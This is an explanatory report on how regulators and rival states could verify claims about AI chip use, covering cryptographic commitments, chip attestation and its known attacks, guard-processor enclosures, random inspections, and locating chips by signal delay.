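# Hardware-Enabled Verification of AI Compute and Model-Weight Access by Outside Parties

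## What is to be verified, and the basic tools

In AI compute verification, an outside party checks claims about what AI chips computed, how the models that run on them came about, and who had access to those models. A regulator may want such checks to enforce a law, and a state may want them before it signs an agreement with a rival. The owner of the chips will usually not show anyone the evidence that would settle these claims.

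Suppose a developer with a cluster of ten thousand AI chips claims that last month the cluster served one approved model to customers and trained nothing. A regulator wants proof, but the developer will not hand over the model and has promised its customers that nobody reads their prompts.

A model is stored as a very long list of learned numbers, called its weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Training sets those numbers by running data through the model and repeatedly adjusting the weights. Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs. The chips in today's large data centres can do both, which is why the claim is open to doubt. Computation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a US executive order,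 no longer in force, that required developers to report any system trained with more than 10^26 operations. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second performs about 10^21 FLOP in a month, so in the month that the claim covers, the developer's ten thousand chips could put about 10^25 FLOP into a secret training run, a tenth of that threshold.

Querying a model from outside does little to verify what a provider is running. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a proposal for cryptographic proofs of inference, lists substitutions a provider could make unseen behind its public interface: a smaller model, a compressed copy of the advertised one, a shortened context, or a stored answer to a similar question. Each saves money, and when substitutions are rare, the output text does not reveal them. Even a regulator who could confirm every public answer would not know about a training run on the next rack.

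Falsely claiming that chips are running inference rather than training has become a more serious concern since October 2026, when a group of researchers proposed a long halt to the training of new frontier models and a switch in production to chips that are practical only for inference. Members of the group argue in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that a cheater would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to convince the world that all of them were doing something like lucrative inference. Holliday, a philosopher in the group, explains in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that the new chips would restrict operations that training needs. Until they replace the old chips, someone has to check what the old ones are doing.

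### Four things to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), a RAND working paper, borrows two terms from computer security. The prover makes a claim and tries to convince others of it, and in this setting it is the party that runs the chips. The verifier is the outside party that checks the claim. Either may be a government. The prover starts with most of the advantages. For example, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), a study of power meters as a check, assumes that the prover controls the workload, the input values, the number formats, and the chips' clock speeds and idle states, while the verifier has one trusted meter.

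In the scheme of Baker and colleagues the prover first declares, confidentially, which large clusters it owns and what it used them for. The verifier then has four subgoals, shown here with what each would mean for the developer's cluster:

- 1.A: the declared work happened as claimed. The approved model, and no other, produced last month's answers.
- 1.B: the declared work meets the rules. The model really has its approval, and nobody used it for a forbidden purpose.
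- 2.A: known data centres ran nothing else. No training run shared the cluster with the customers.
- 2.B: no data centres are hidden. The developer has no second cluster that it left off the list.

If all four hold, compliance follows by plain logic. If three hold firmly and one is shaky, a sensible cheater goes for the shaky one, so Baker and colleagues put a regime's chance of catching a violation at roughly that of its weakest subgoal. (They note that this ignores a cheater who spreads small violations over several.)

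Neither power metering nor re-execution is a complete check. The power-meter study has to assume that the declared work ran, because a meter cannot confirm it. Re-execution means running a sample of the claimed work again to see whether it gives the claimed result. A developer's inference may pass this check while some of the developer's chips do undeclared work.

From here on, this report covers only data centres that the verifier already knows about. Finding hidden ones takes intelligence work and tracing chips through the supply chain, which is different work from inspecting a known site. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) also leaves that task out of its design. This report excludes small clusters too. Baker and colleagues consider only thousands of high-end chips running for months, because a hundred gaming cards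 have about as much computing power as 33 Nvidia H100s, so monitoring AI chips by the dozen would mean monitoring gamers as well.

For the checking itself they propose six layers, each a family of similar methods that could in principle cover all four subgoals alone:

1. security features built into the AI chips;
2. network taps, devices that copy or fingerprint the traffic on a cable;
3. analogue sensors such as power meters, together with re-execution;
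4. whistleblower programmes;
5. interviews with staff;
6. national intelligence work.

The layers are meant to back one another up, so a trick that defeats a chip's security features should not stop the tap on the cable from working. This is more a plan than a finding, and Baker and colleagues themselves expected a capable state to get around the three hardware layers until engineers had made substantial progress on them.

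Whistleblower programmes and interviews are the other source of assurance, and they could start soonest because they need no new technology. It is unclear how much they would detect, because that depends on how many people a violation involves, how loyal those people are and how well they lie.

### Hash, commitment, signature, protected processor

The hardware methods lean on a few tools from cryptography and chip design.

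A hash is a short fingerprint of data. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns the word "hello" into 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into a very different 64 that begin 185f8db3. A terabyte of server records also becomes 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the fingerprint to the data, or to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. But a verifier who suspects that a record contains either "yes" or "no" can hash both words and see which one matches. To prevent this, a careful prover adds a long random string to a short record before hashing it, and keeps the string with the record.

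A commitment is a hash handed over now that binds the prover to data it may have to produce later. Suppose that every night the developer sends the regulator the hashes of that day's records. Three months later, the regulator asks for record 48,112. The developer produces it, and someone hashes it again. If the developer has changed the record since sending the original hash, the two hashes won't match. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) applies the idea to a single run of a model. The prover commits to the full trace of the computation and then reveals only a small number of entries. This takes little computation, but the guarantee is limited to detecting substitute models that behave substantially differently from the right one.

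A commitment also doesn't prove that the record is true, because the developer can hash a false record as easily as a true one. How far the record can be trusted therefore depends heavily on who makes the hash and when.

A digital signature is a code that the holder of a private key attaches to a message. Nobody without the private key could produce the code, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Suppose a regulator's network tap must send its hashes over the developer's own line. If the tap signs each hash, the developer cannot substitute a different one without invalidating the signature. The developer could still cut the line, but the regulator would notice that the hashes had stopped. The private key must stay secret, because anyone who extracts it can sign any message.

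A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor, built so that the machine's owner cannot read or alter what happens inside. Processing data in TEEs is called confidential computing, and Baker and colleagues describe how several parties could use it together. Each party encrypts its data and releases it only to one particular program on particular hardware, after reading the program's code. The hardware runs the program without exposing the data, and a signature confirms that the result came from that program. For example, the developer could supply its weights and the regulator could supply its secret test questions, and the program would output a score.

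Versions of this exist. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft's Azure cloud serves a language model inside a protected virtual machine and publishes a policy that names the approved versions of the model, the software and the standing instructions. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests with Anthropic. But *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of governance tools for inference, found that neither Google's nor Amazon's main model service exposes TEE-protected inference to customers, and that OpenAI and Anthropic do not document any. Anthropic has published a technical design, but it is not yet a product. All of these systems also depend on attestation, a signed statement of what the hardware is and what it loaded, and therefore on the company that made the chip.

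### Two settings

Whether that last dependence is tolerable varies with who is checking whom.

When an auditor or regulator checks a company, the verifier suspects the company of cutting corners, such as by substituting a cheaper model, leaving a training run unreported or skipping a safety test. The company fears for its weights, its code and its customers' data, and O'Gara and colleagues also worry that governments could use the same machinery for surveillance. But the two sides share a legal system, and both may well be willing to trust the chip maker. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and laptops, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would follow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). This access is a real opening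 for verification, but it would not by itself show evaluators what ten thousand chips did last month.

Rival states may have no chip maker that both trust. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes the worst case, in which each government colludes with its companies. The prover, working with all of its companies, tries to break the agreement undetected, while the verifier tries to use the inspection to steal weights, code and training data. Researchers have sabotaged chips by changing only the doping of the silicon, which adds no circuitry and is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Cankaya therefore assumes that a state will not trust any chip made outside its borders, and has each side bring its own.

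The fears are also larger. The verifier fears being fooled and holding back while its rival pulls ahead, and the prover fears revealing so much that it weakens its own security. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls this conflict between disclosure and security the transparency-security tradeoff. Under some agreements, each state would be both prover and verifier, and would have both fears about the same equipment.

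The United States and China have not yet put any such agreement in writing, so a verifier would have no text to check either country against. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the two had agreed to hold talks, with a first meeting due by November. In November the US Treasury secretary said that presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting contains this.

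### A cheater who does not want to be caught

Not every chip and cable needs perfect protection, even against an intelligence service with unlimited patience, according to an argument usually drawn from *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010). The paper is about cryptographic protocols. Cryptographers had mostly worked with two kinds of adversary. A semi-honest adversary follows the rules but snoops, while a malicious one may do anything, and protocols that withstood malicious adversaries were slow. Aumann and Lindell added the covert adversary, which is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. They had business, politics and diplomacy in mind.

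Their guarantee leaves cheating possible but sets a minimum risk of being caught, using a deterrence factor ε that is above 0 and at most 1. If a strategy would cheat successfully with probability p, the honest parties catch it with probability at least ε × p.

One construction shows where the savings come from. The sender prepares ten scrambled copies of a computation, the receiver opens and inspects nine at random, and the two use the tenth. A single doctored copy escapes detection only if it is the one left unopened, about one time in ten. Using three copies, with a matching change elsewhere in the protocol, gives an ε of one half.

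Cankaya applies the idea to data centres. Deterrence works when the chance of detection times the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. If a state would lose twenty times as much from exposure as it would gain from cheating, any chance of detection above 5% is enough to deter it. Random sampling is useful because the verifier only has to catch the cheater once. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks would have about a 96% chance of exposing a prover that misreports one record in a thousand, however many records there are.

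The theorem does not apply here, because it covers exact protocols whose ε can be calculated, and nobody can calculate ε for a building full of cables. Cankaya also concedes that a state could rehearse its attack in secret on a replica and try only what had worked reliably there, which reduces the defender's advantage. A government might accept quite poor odds if it expected a secret model to decide a war, and being caught may have no real consequences if the prover can plausibly blame every mismatch on a faulty component.

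### From capture to a ruling

Cankaya's draft joins these tools into a chain of evidence. For the developer's cluster, between states or between a company and a very wary regulator, it would run like this:

1. Capture. A tap on the cable between the cluster and the outside world records everything that crosses, with no idea which bytes are a customer's prompt and which are maintenance.
2. Commitment. The tap sends out hashes and nothing else. The developer recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure that no secrets are leaving with them. It keeps the underlying data and writes a manifest, its list of which recorded data belongs to which claimed workload.
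3. Evaluation. Weeks or months later the regulator picks hashes at random. The matching data goes into an auditing environment, an isolated set of machines on the developer's own site, where each side's computers compare it with the hashes and the manifest, re-execute the claimed inference and screen it against the rules.
4. Disclosure. If the two sides' computers agree, an answer in a format fixed beforehand comes out, by default little more than a list of the hashes that passed.
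5. Adjudication. If something failed, people have to find out why and decide what follows.

Separating capture from evaluation protects secrecy and also lets the regulator re-examine old records with newer analysis software, so a cheater has to fool programs that haven't been written yet. The drawback is that the developer must store the data, or be able to reproduce it exactly, for as long as the agreement runs.

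Most of the chain exists only as a design. Cankaya and colleagues have specified the gateway that would do the capturing, and they expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

Cankaya distinguishes three ways the evaluation can go wrong. If the developer cannot produce data that matches its commitment, it has failed outright. If re-execution gives a different result, either the developer described the work falsely or the equipment malfunctioned, and someone must investigate. If the two sides' computers disagree with each other, no answer leaves the room, and this also requires an investigation. The draft leaves open what an investigation would involve, as partly a political question. Baker and colleagues outline escalating steps, from a request for clarification through more intrusive checks to a temporary shutdown of the cluster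 or partial penalties.

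## Chip attestation

Chips can provide evidence about the cluster they belong to. In remote attestation, a machine sends a signed statement about its state to a distant party. The technique comes from ordinary computer security. For example, a hospital's system might send patient records only to a computer that can show it is in a known good state.

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines terms for the roles in attestation. The Internet Engineering Task Force publishes it for information, not as a formal standard. The attester is the machine that makes claims about itself, the verifier appraises those claims, and the relying party decides what to do about the result. A manufacturer usually fills two more roles. As endorser, it vouches that the machine measures and signs properly, and as reference value provider, it publishes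 the measurements expected from an unaltered machine.

In an AI agreement, the "verifier" is the regulator or the rival state, which the RFC calls the "relying party". Below, "appraiser" means the RFC's verifier, which may be only a program that compares hashes.

### One attestation, step by step

Suppose the regulator wants to know whether one of the developer's servers is running the approved inference program.

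1. At the factory, the chip maker fuses a private signing key into the chip. In NVIDIA's current data-centre GPUs, neither software nor firmware nor the host machine ever sees this key, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. The maker also signs a certificate for the matching public key, and that certificate is its endorsement.
2. When the machine powers on, a small program in read-only memory runs first. It hashes the next program before starting it, that program hashes the one after, and so on up to the inference software. Each hash goes into a register that software can add to but cannot rewrite, so a doctored program cannot remove the record of itself. This is a measured boot. (A secure boot goes further and refuses to start firmware that lacks the maker's signature.)
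3. The regulator sends the machine a fresh random number. Without it, the developer could save Monday's report and send it again on Friday, after loading something else.
4. The machine puts the hashes, its hardware and firmware versions and the random number into a report. It signs the report with an attestation key, which carries a certificate based on the fused key.
5. The appraiser follows the chain of signatures back to the chip maker's own certificate and checks that the random number is the right one. It compares the hashes with the maker's reference values and with the hash of the approved program. It also looks up the firmware version, because a version with a newly discovered flaw no longer deserves trust.
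6. The regulator applies its own policy to the result. It may accept the server, demand an update or open an inquiry. The developer can use the same result to decide whether the machine should receive the key that decrypts the weights.

The result can reach the regulator in two ways. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the developer's machine sends its evidence to the appraiser, gets a result back and shows it to anyone who asks. In the background-check model, the regulator receives the evidence and forwards it to the appraiser. The regulator sees less about the developer's machines in the passport model, but has to trust an appraiser that dealt with the developer directly.

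### Several chips at once

A large model needs many GPUs, and each GPU takes its work from a CPU. A report from the GPU alone would not reveal a doctored CPU. Birkholz and colleagues treat a machine that combines these processors as a composite device, in which every part produces its own evidence. One part, the lead attester, collects this evidence and adds a description of how the parts fit together.

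*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how this works on NVIDIA's hardware. An Intel or AMD CPU hosts a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the real computer's operator cannot read. The GPU driver inside the virtual machine and the firmware on the GPU establish a shared key and encrypt the data that passes between them. An attestation service then checks the GPU's report together with the CPU's measurements, and programs may run on the GPU only after that check succeeds. The evidence about the GPU is therefore only as good as the protection on the CPU, which comes from a different company.

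GPUs also exchange data with one another over NVIDIA's fast NVLink connections. On the Hopper generation, a confidential virtual machine can hold one GPU or a full set of eight, but traffic between the eight is unencrypted. NVIDIA states that attestation in the eight-GPU mode covers the switches as well as the GPUs. Blackwell, the next generation, also joins up to eight GPUs and encrypts the links. The newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, is a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and VentureBeat describes it as the first to extend confidential computing across a whole rack. NVIDIA lists the system's chips as in full production and is also the source of the claims about its security.

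With eight chips to a machine and one report per machine, the developer's ten thousand chips would produce 1,250 reports. Racks of 72 chips would reduce that to about 139. Either way, the regulator must also check that the parts named in a report are physically together. In a relay attack, a machine without a genuine chip passes the regulator's random number to a genuine chip somewhere else and returns that chip's answer. In a June conference talk, Nertney and Gilson (2026), both of NVIDIA, listed relay and substitution attacks among the industry's open problems, along with gaps in the standards for attestation policy.

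Speed is less of an obstacle than it was. NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance with confidential computing switched on. In its tests of one large open model on a Blackwell machine, throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on prompt length and the number of simultaneous requests. These figures are for inference, and training depends much more on the links between machines.

### What a valid report leaves open

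If the keys are safe and the chip is sound, a valid report proves that a genuine chip of a certain model, with certain firmware, had loaded a certain program when it produced the report. This provides partial evidence that the developer used the declared software (part of subgoal 1.A), without revealing the weights.

Attestation doesn't show what people did with the program. An approved inference server gives the same report whether users ask it for help with homework or with a cyberattack. For attestation to cover a rule about use, the rule has to be part of the measured program, for instance as a filter that every prompt must pass, and somebody has to read the code and judge whether the filter works. The regulator also has to be able to connect the hash to the code, which requires a build process that anyone can repeat to get exactly the same binary. Few companies have such a process for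 their inference software, because most such software is complicated and secret.

*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026), a project from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes ways a true report can mislead. For example, settings outside the measurement may change what the program does. The security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's private AI system and found that unmeasured settings were a major source of weaknesses, with feature flags and environment variables among the likely causes. Gloria Z considers incomplete measurement perhaps the most likely failure, because a cheater can exploit it without breaking any cryptography.

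Attestation can also miss changes made after start-up, since NVIDIA describes it as typically a one-time event when the machine starts. Someone who breaks into the running operating system can swap files after the boot process has correctly measured them. A regulator can send new random numbers every hour, but a machine that only re-sends its start-up measurements will pass each time. One remedy, used by the company Tinfoil, is to measure a small boot program that then enforces a fixed configuration and collects the GPUs' reports itself.

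The largest gap in attestation is that the report does not cover everything the hardware runs. The operator of an attested machine could start a second confidential virtual machine on the same hardware, with a different model and no monitoring, and neither virtual machine could detect the other. In NVIDIA's present modes, a GPU belongs to one virtual machine at a time, so the second would have to use spare GPUs or wait for the first to shut down. Even a small share of the hardware could matter. By Gloria Z's rough calculation, 1% of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each doing 10^15 FLOP per second, would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 100 days, which is the strict threshold in a draft treaty from the same institute. Proving that the chips did nothing else therefore requires a count of all the work they could have done, which attestation alone does not provide.

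### Trusting the maker and the owner

Chip attestation depends on a private key that the chip maker put in the chip. Anyone who holds such a key, or can certify a new one, can sign a valid report for any measurements without owning a chip. Gloria Z calls this the hardest part of TEE hardware to accept. In practice, it means trusting AMD, Intel and NVIDIA. NVIDIA also runs an appraisal service for its own GPUs. A regulator could appraise reports itself, but the endorsements and reference values would still come from the chip maker.

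A national regulator may find that tolerable, because NVIDIA has little to gain from forging reports for one customer and a great deal to lose.

The machine's owner is a bigger worry. Confidential computing was developed to protect a cloud company's tenants from each other and from prying administrators. Birkholz and colleagues note that physical possession of a device makes several attacks possible, so a verifier may choose to trust devices on its own premises but not those that others own. An AI regulator doesn't have that option, because every device it wants to trust is on the premises of the party under suspicion.

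In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protected environments. It requires physical access to the server and less than $1,000 of equipment. In some cases, the researchers obtained attestation keys from "fully updated machines in trusted status", The Hacker News (2025) quotes them as saying. With those keys they could also defeat NVIDIA's GPU attestation and run AI workloads without any protection. Two attacks disclosed shortly before, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on servers with an older type of memory, SecurityWeek reports, whereas TEE.fail works on the newest products.

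Intel and AMD both published advisories, but neither plans to issue mitigations, according to SC Media. Nertney and Mandakolathur had already promised that NVIDIA's system would protect against basic physical attacks, but excluded "sophisticated physical attacks". That boundary seems generous to the vendor if an attack that costs less than a laptop counts as sophisticated. Locked cages and cameras may be enough for a cloud customer who fears a rogue technician, but in verification the technician works for the party being checked.

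The developer could use a stolen attestation key to sign a report that describes approved inference while it runs a secret training job. Step 5 would not detect this, because the firmware is up to date and the signature is valid. The regulator can limit the damage by keeping a list of which key belongs to which machine, so that the developer needs a separate stolen key for each machine it wants to hide.

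### A guard processor in a sealed box

One response is to have a separate processor monitor the AI chip instead of relying on the chip's own reports. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the British research funder ARIA, proposes a design called FlexHEG. It puts each AI chip, or a small group of them, in a sealed enclosure with a second processor, called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, which can read them. It encrypts what leaves and signs claims about what the chip did. Guarantee processors in different enclosures can combine their records into one statement about a large job, such as that a training run stayed below an agreed amount of computation, without revealing the exact amount.

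The enclosure is meant to stop the owner from doing what the TEE.fail researchers did. If someone tries to open it, a detection circuit wipes the secret keys, and in a stricter version it also blows microscopic fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. Anyone could inspect all the designs.

The guarantee processor needs more control for some promises than for others. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, favour an interlock, in which the guarantee processor directly controls the chip's data path. A modified network card could do this. The verifier then does not have to trust the AI chip's internals, because any data the chip exchanges with other chips has to pass through the guarantee processor. The interlock would also make it harder to run a second, unreported job across many machines, which ordinary attestation does not rule out.

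They make a similar distinction for the enclosure. To verify what has already happened, the enclosure only needs to show marks of tampering, since these would expose a cheater who wants to stay hidden. A promise about the future is harder to secure. Marks would not deter a state that decides to abandon the agreement openly, so the enclosure would have to disable the chip before the owner could reach the controls.

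The guarantee processor's rules can be updated, but an update takes effect only if enough of the parties named beforehand have signed it. The required signatories could be the chip's owner alone or a majority of a group of states. The design can also require regular updates, for example every three months, and block the chip if none arrives. This keeps the security current, but it also lets the signatories disable the chip by withholding updates. Ansari (2026) argues in the feasibility study *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that many states would refuse to give anyone such power over their chips, and that nobody has worked out in detail how to share it. FlexHEG allows an agreement that needs only verification to leave enforcement out.

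Petrie and Aarne wanted the system ready by 2027, for the data centres that companies are building this decade. But they roughly estimate that redesigning chips to include it would take one to four years, and that older chips would still matter for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If a chip maker had started in April 2025, when they wrote, the process would finish between the end of 2028 and early 2033. The remaining option is to retrofit servers with a separate device, which could go into a spare slot and read the GPU's memory. NVIDIA's confidential mode currently blocks outside devices from reading that memory, so the two protections conflict. Ansari adds that a single guard is a single point of failure, and that no published work addresses how much performance would drop if all of a chip's traffic had to go through it.

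### Chips that neither rival trusts

Ansari sorts attackers into three tiers. Commercial firms will mostly look for logical flaws, such as weak firmware checks, while well-funded groups outside government can manage some physical attacks. States can take a chip apart and edit its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips one by one would be slow and uneconomical. A state poses a more serious danger if it inserts a backdoor during design, manufacture or packaging, because the backdoor will then be in every chip of a production run.

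Trust in attestation between rivals therefore depends on who made the chip. Gloria Z thinks it would probably be unacceptable for a treaty to rely only on chip makers headquartered in one country. If a Chinese data centre used NVIDIA chips, the Chinese government would have to worry that the attestation hardware reports more to the US government than it should. If the chips were Chinese, the US government would have to worry that they report whatever the Chinese government wants. Inspecting a sample of the chips would not fully resolve these concerns, because inspectors would probably miss sabotage by doping.

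Open designs help with part of this because both governments can inspect them. OpenTitan and Caliptra, for example, are public designs for the small security processors that hold keys and check firmware, and some open silicon is already used in commercial products such as Chromebooks. But even years of study would not show whether the factory followed the design, and if the governments sent an auditor to check, they would have to trust the auditor.

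Nuclear arms control ran into the same difficulty. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on instruments that would confirm that a closed container held weapon plutonium and reveal nothing else about it. The host feared that the electronics would leak secrets, the inspectors feared that they would give false readings, and neither side could resolve both fears by supplying the equipment itself. Researchers at Princeton later built such a detector around a 1970s processor, which was designed before anyone had a reason to sabotage it for this purpose and has only a few thousand transistors, compared with 80 billion in an NVIDIA H100. If two rivals ever agree on a common chip, it will more likely be a small guard chip than the AI chip itself, though a guard chip that must keep up with an AI chip's traffic cannot be as simple as the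 Princeton device.

### Seals, cameras and inspections

Since no chip withstands every attack by its owner, chip-based proof needs people and equipment around it. Ansari's view is that hardware for a treaty does not have to be tamper-proof. It should meet a standard closer to the IAEA's, under which an attack leaves evidence that an inspector can find later. That calls for a few unglamorous measures:

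- seals or enclosures that show whether anyone has opened a server or a chip;
- cameras on the racks, with their own protection against tampering;
- records of who entered the hall, and controls on who may;
- monitoring of the factories and shipments that supply the enclosures and guard processors;
- visits at short notice, on which inspectors check the seals and take some chips away to cut open.

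Inspectors can keep the visits manageable by examining a random sample of chips. Suppose the developer has tampered with 100 of its 10,000 chips and inspectors examine 300. If inspection always reveals tampering, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. If only ten chips are altered, the chance falls to about 26%, but ten chips are too few to train a frontier model. The main uncertainty is how often inspection would reveal tampering by a state's best laboratory, which nobody can quantify.

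Inspection is also the most mature part. Ansari's study reviews the literature and rates twenty hardware mechanisms on a scale from "currently deployable", meaning that a working prototype or product exists, to "speculative", meaning a concept with no clear route to a working version. The ratings that bear on attestation are these:

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centres | Currently deployable |
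| Remote attestation with today's commercial TEEs | Near-term |
| Remote attestation that withstands a hostile state | Requires R&D |
| Proof of what an AI workload did, using TEEs | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG claims | Requires R&D |
| Training runs that start only with several parties' signatures | Speculative |

The mechanisms that a treaty most needs are the least ready, and Ansari warns that they may arrive after chip manufacture has spread to more countries, too late for anyone to insist on them. Ansari bases the ratings on other people's publications and takes the more cautious rating where they disagree. At least one premise is out of date. Ansari marks TEEs down on the grounds that GPU confidential computing cannot span several GPUs, but NVIDIA had documented eight-GPU systems months earlier. The physical attacks of 2025 are still a good reason to keep the low rating for anything that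 must withstand a state.

Companies might build much of this without a treaty, for a reason Aarne (2025), a co-author of the FlexHEG reports, gives in a short talk, *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*. Aarne argues that operators should treat verifiability as one more security property of a data centre, alongside locks and encryption. Aarne would extend today's patchwork of attestation and confidential computing to the whole building and combine it with tamper-evident cameras that outsiders can access and access controls that outsiders can verify.

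The initial case for chip attestation is commercial. A laboratory could continuously prove to a regulator that it meets its security requirements, customers would have better grounds for trust, and deploying a model in a foreign data centre would become safer. The same equipment might later support an international agreement, for example by showing that a model runs with particular safeguards. Apple, Google and WhatsApp have all published designs for private AI services that rely on attestation, which is some evidence of demand.

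According to Aarne, research and precise standards are missing, and a law or treaty cannot require something that nobody has specified. A year later, Nertney and Gilson were still describing inconsistent implementations. The commercial route also has a limit that better standards will not remove. Customers pay for protection against a dishonest cloud operator who cuts corners. A product that satisfies them may be good enough for a regulator checking a company, but no customer is paying for chips that two hostile governments would both trust.

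## Chip location and fleet reporting

A signed report can show which chip produced it, but not which building the chip is in. A developer's ten thousand chips may all be in the declared hall, or two thousand may be at an undeclared site abroad. Most work on locating chips comes from export control, because the United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China and smugglers get around the restrictions. In that setting, the verifier is a government or the chip maker, and the prover is usually a buyer in a third country. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, expect that the same methods could later help monitor international agreements on AI.

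### Distance from delay

A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so the time a chip takes to answer limits how far away it can be. A check works like this:

1. The verifier sets up a server, called a landmark, at a known place.
2. The landmark sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns the signature.
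4. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against the public key on file for that chip.

If the reply arrives after 10 ms, the signal travelled for at most 5 ms each way, so the chip is within 5 ms × 200 km/ms = 1,000 km of the landmark. Each millisecond of round-trip time adds 100 km to this radius. The chip is usually much closer, because cables bend, routers delay traffic and the chip takes time to sign its reply.

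A chip's owner can delay its reply by waiting before answering or using a roundabout route, but delay can only make the chip look farther away, which enlarges the circle in which it could be. To make a chip in China look as if it were in Malaysia, the owner would have to speed the signal up, and the speed of light limits that. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is near the server timing it, but a slow reply doesn't show whether the chip is near or far. The verifier has to count slow replies and silence as failed checks, because otherwise smugglers could evade the check by delaying or withholding replies.

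A landmark in Singapore can distinguish a chip in Malaysia from one in China by how quickly the chip replies. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 km away, so a chip there needs about 20 ms to reply over fibre. A chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away, could reply in little more than 3 ms over a direct line. A limit of 10 ms separates the two while allowing for router delays. A landmark in California could not separate them, because a reply after 150 ms only places the chip within 15,000 km, a range that includes both China and Malaysia. This is why Avellar and Grunewald want dense networks of landmarks near the countries where smuggling is most likely.

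With several landmarks, the chip must be where all the circles overlap. O'Gara and colleagues also describe statistical methods, which estimate the chip's most likely location by comparing the delays with past measurements for each landmark. These methods can be more precise, but they lack the one-sided guarantee, because an owner can shift the estimate by selectively delaying replies by the right amounts.

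### What the bound assumes

The check locates the private key rather than the chip itself. If the owner extracts the key, a cheap computer next to the landmark can answer while the chip runs in another country. The physical attacks of 2025 make extraction a realistic worry, and Petrie and colleagues argue that better protection for the key would make location checks much more trustworthy than today's hardware allows. A relay attack doesn't help a cheater who lacks the key, because the round trip to the distant chip still takes time.

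The bound also depends on the assumed signal speed. Radio links and hollow-core fibre carry signals at close to 300 km per millisecond, so a verifier that faces a well-equipped state should take a 10 ms round trip to mean a distance of up to 1,500 km, not 1,000 km. The Singapore test still works at this speed, because a reply from Hainan would take about 13 ms. Ordinary internet traffic is slower than the speeds used to calculate both distances. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an owner with private fibre and fast connections could make a chip appear to be somewhere it is not. This would fool a verifier that has tuned its estimates to ordinary traffic, but not one that uses the physical limit.

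The verifier has to trust the landmarks, because an adversary who controls one can report a false round-trip time. A regulator could use landmarks run by the chip maker, but two rival states would each want their own, on or near the other's territory.

Location checks need not reveal much. Petrie and colleagues expect precision at about the level of a country, unless the landmark is very close. In their design, a chip could measure its own position and disclose only that it is in a permitted area. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also rates timing checks as feasible but fairly imprecise. It adds that a strong guarantee processor would make them unnecessary, because it could enforce rules wherever the chip was.

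Landmark-based location checks work only once a chip has power and a network connection, so they give little protection during shipping and storage, when a smuggler may prefer to act. A verifier with a list of every chip sold could at least notice which ones never come online.

### Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence is the closest thing to such a system in commercial use. NVIDIA introduced it in December 2025 as an optional service for keeping data centres running, and now also presents it as an anti-smuggling tool.

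The customer installs a small open-source program on each server. According to NVIDIA, the program records each GPU's power draw, temperature, clock speed, memory use, utilization and errors, and the server's processor, disk and network use and software versions. It sends these readings to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. The service also uses attestation to check integrity, daily or on demand. NVIDIA supports these checks only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, though older Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, can still send readings.

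Customers see their own fleet on a dashboard and can download reports to share with others. NVIDIA hosts the service and gathers anonymous fault data from all users, but it does not automatically receive every customer's location data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. For a verifier, the readings are weaker evidence than the integrity checks because they come from software on the customer's own server, where a dishonest customer might alter them.

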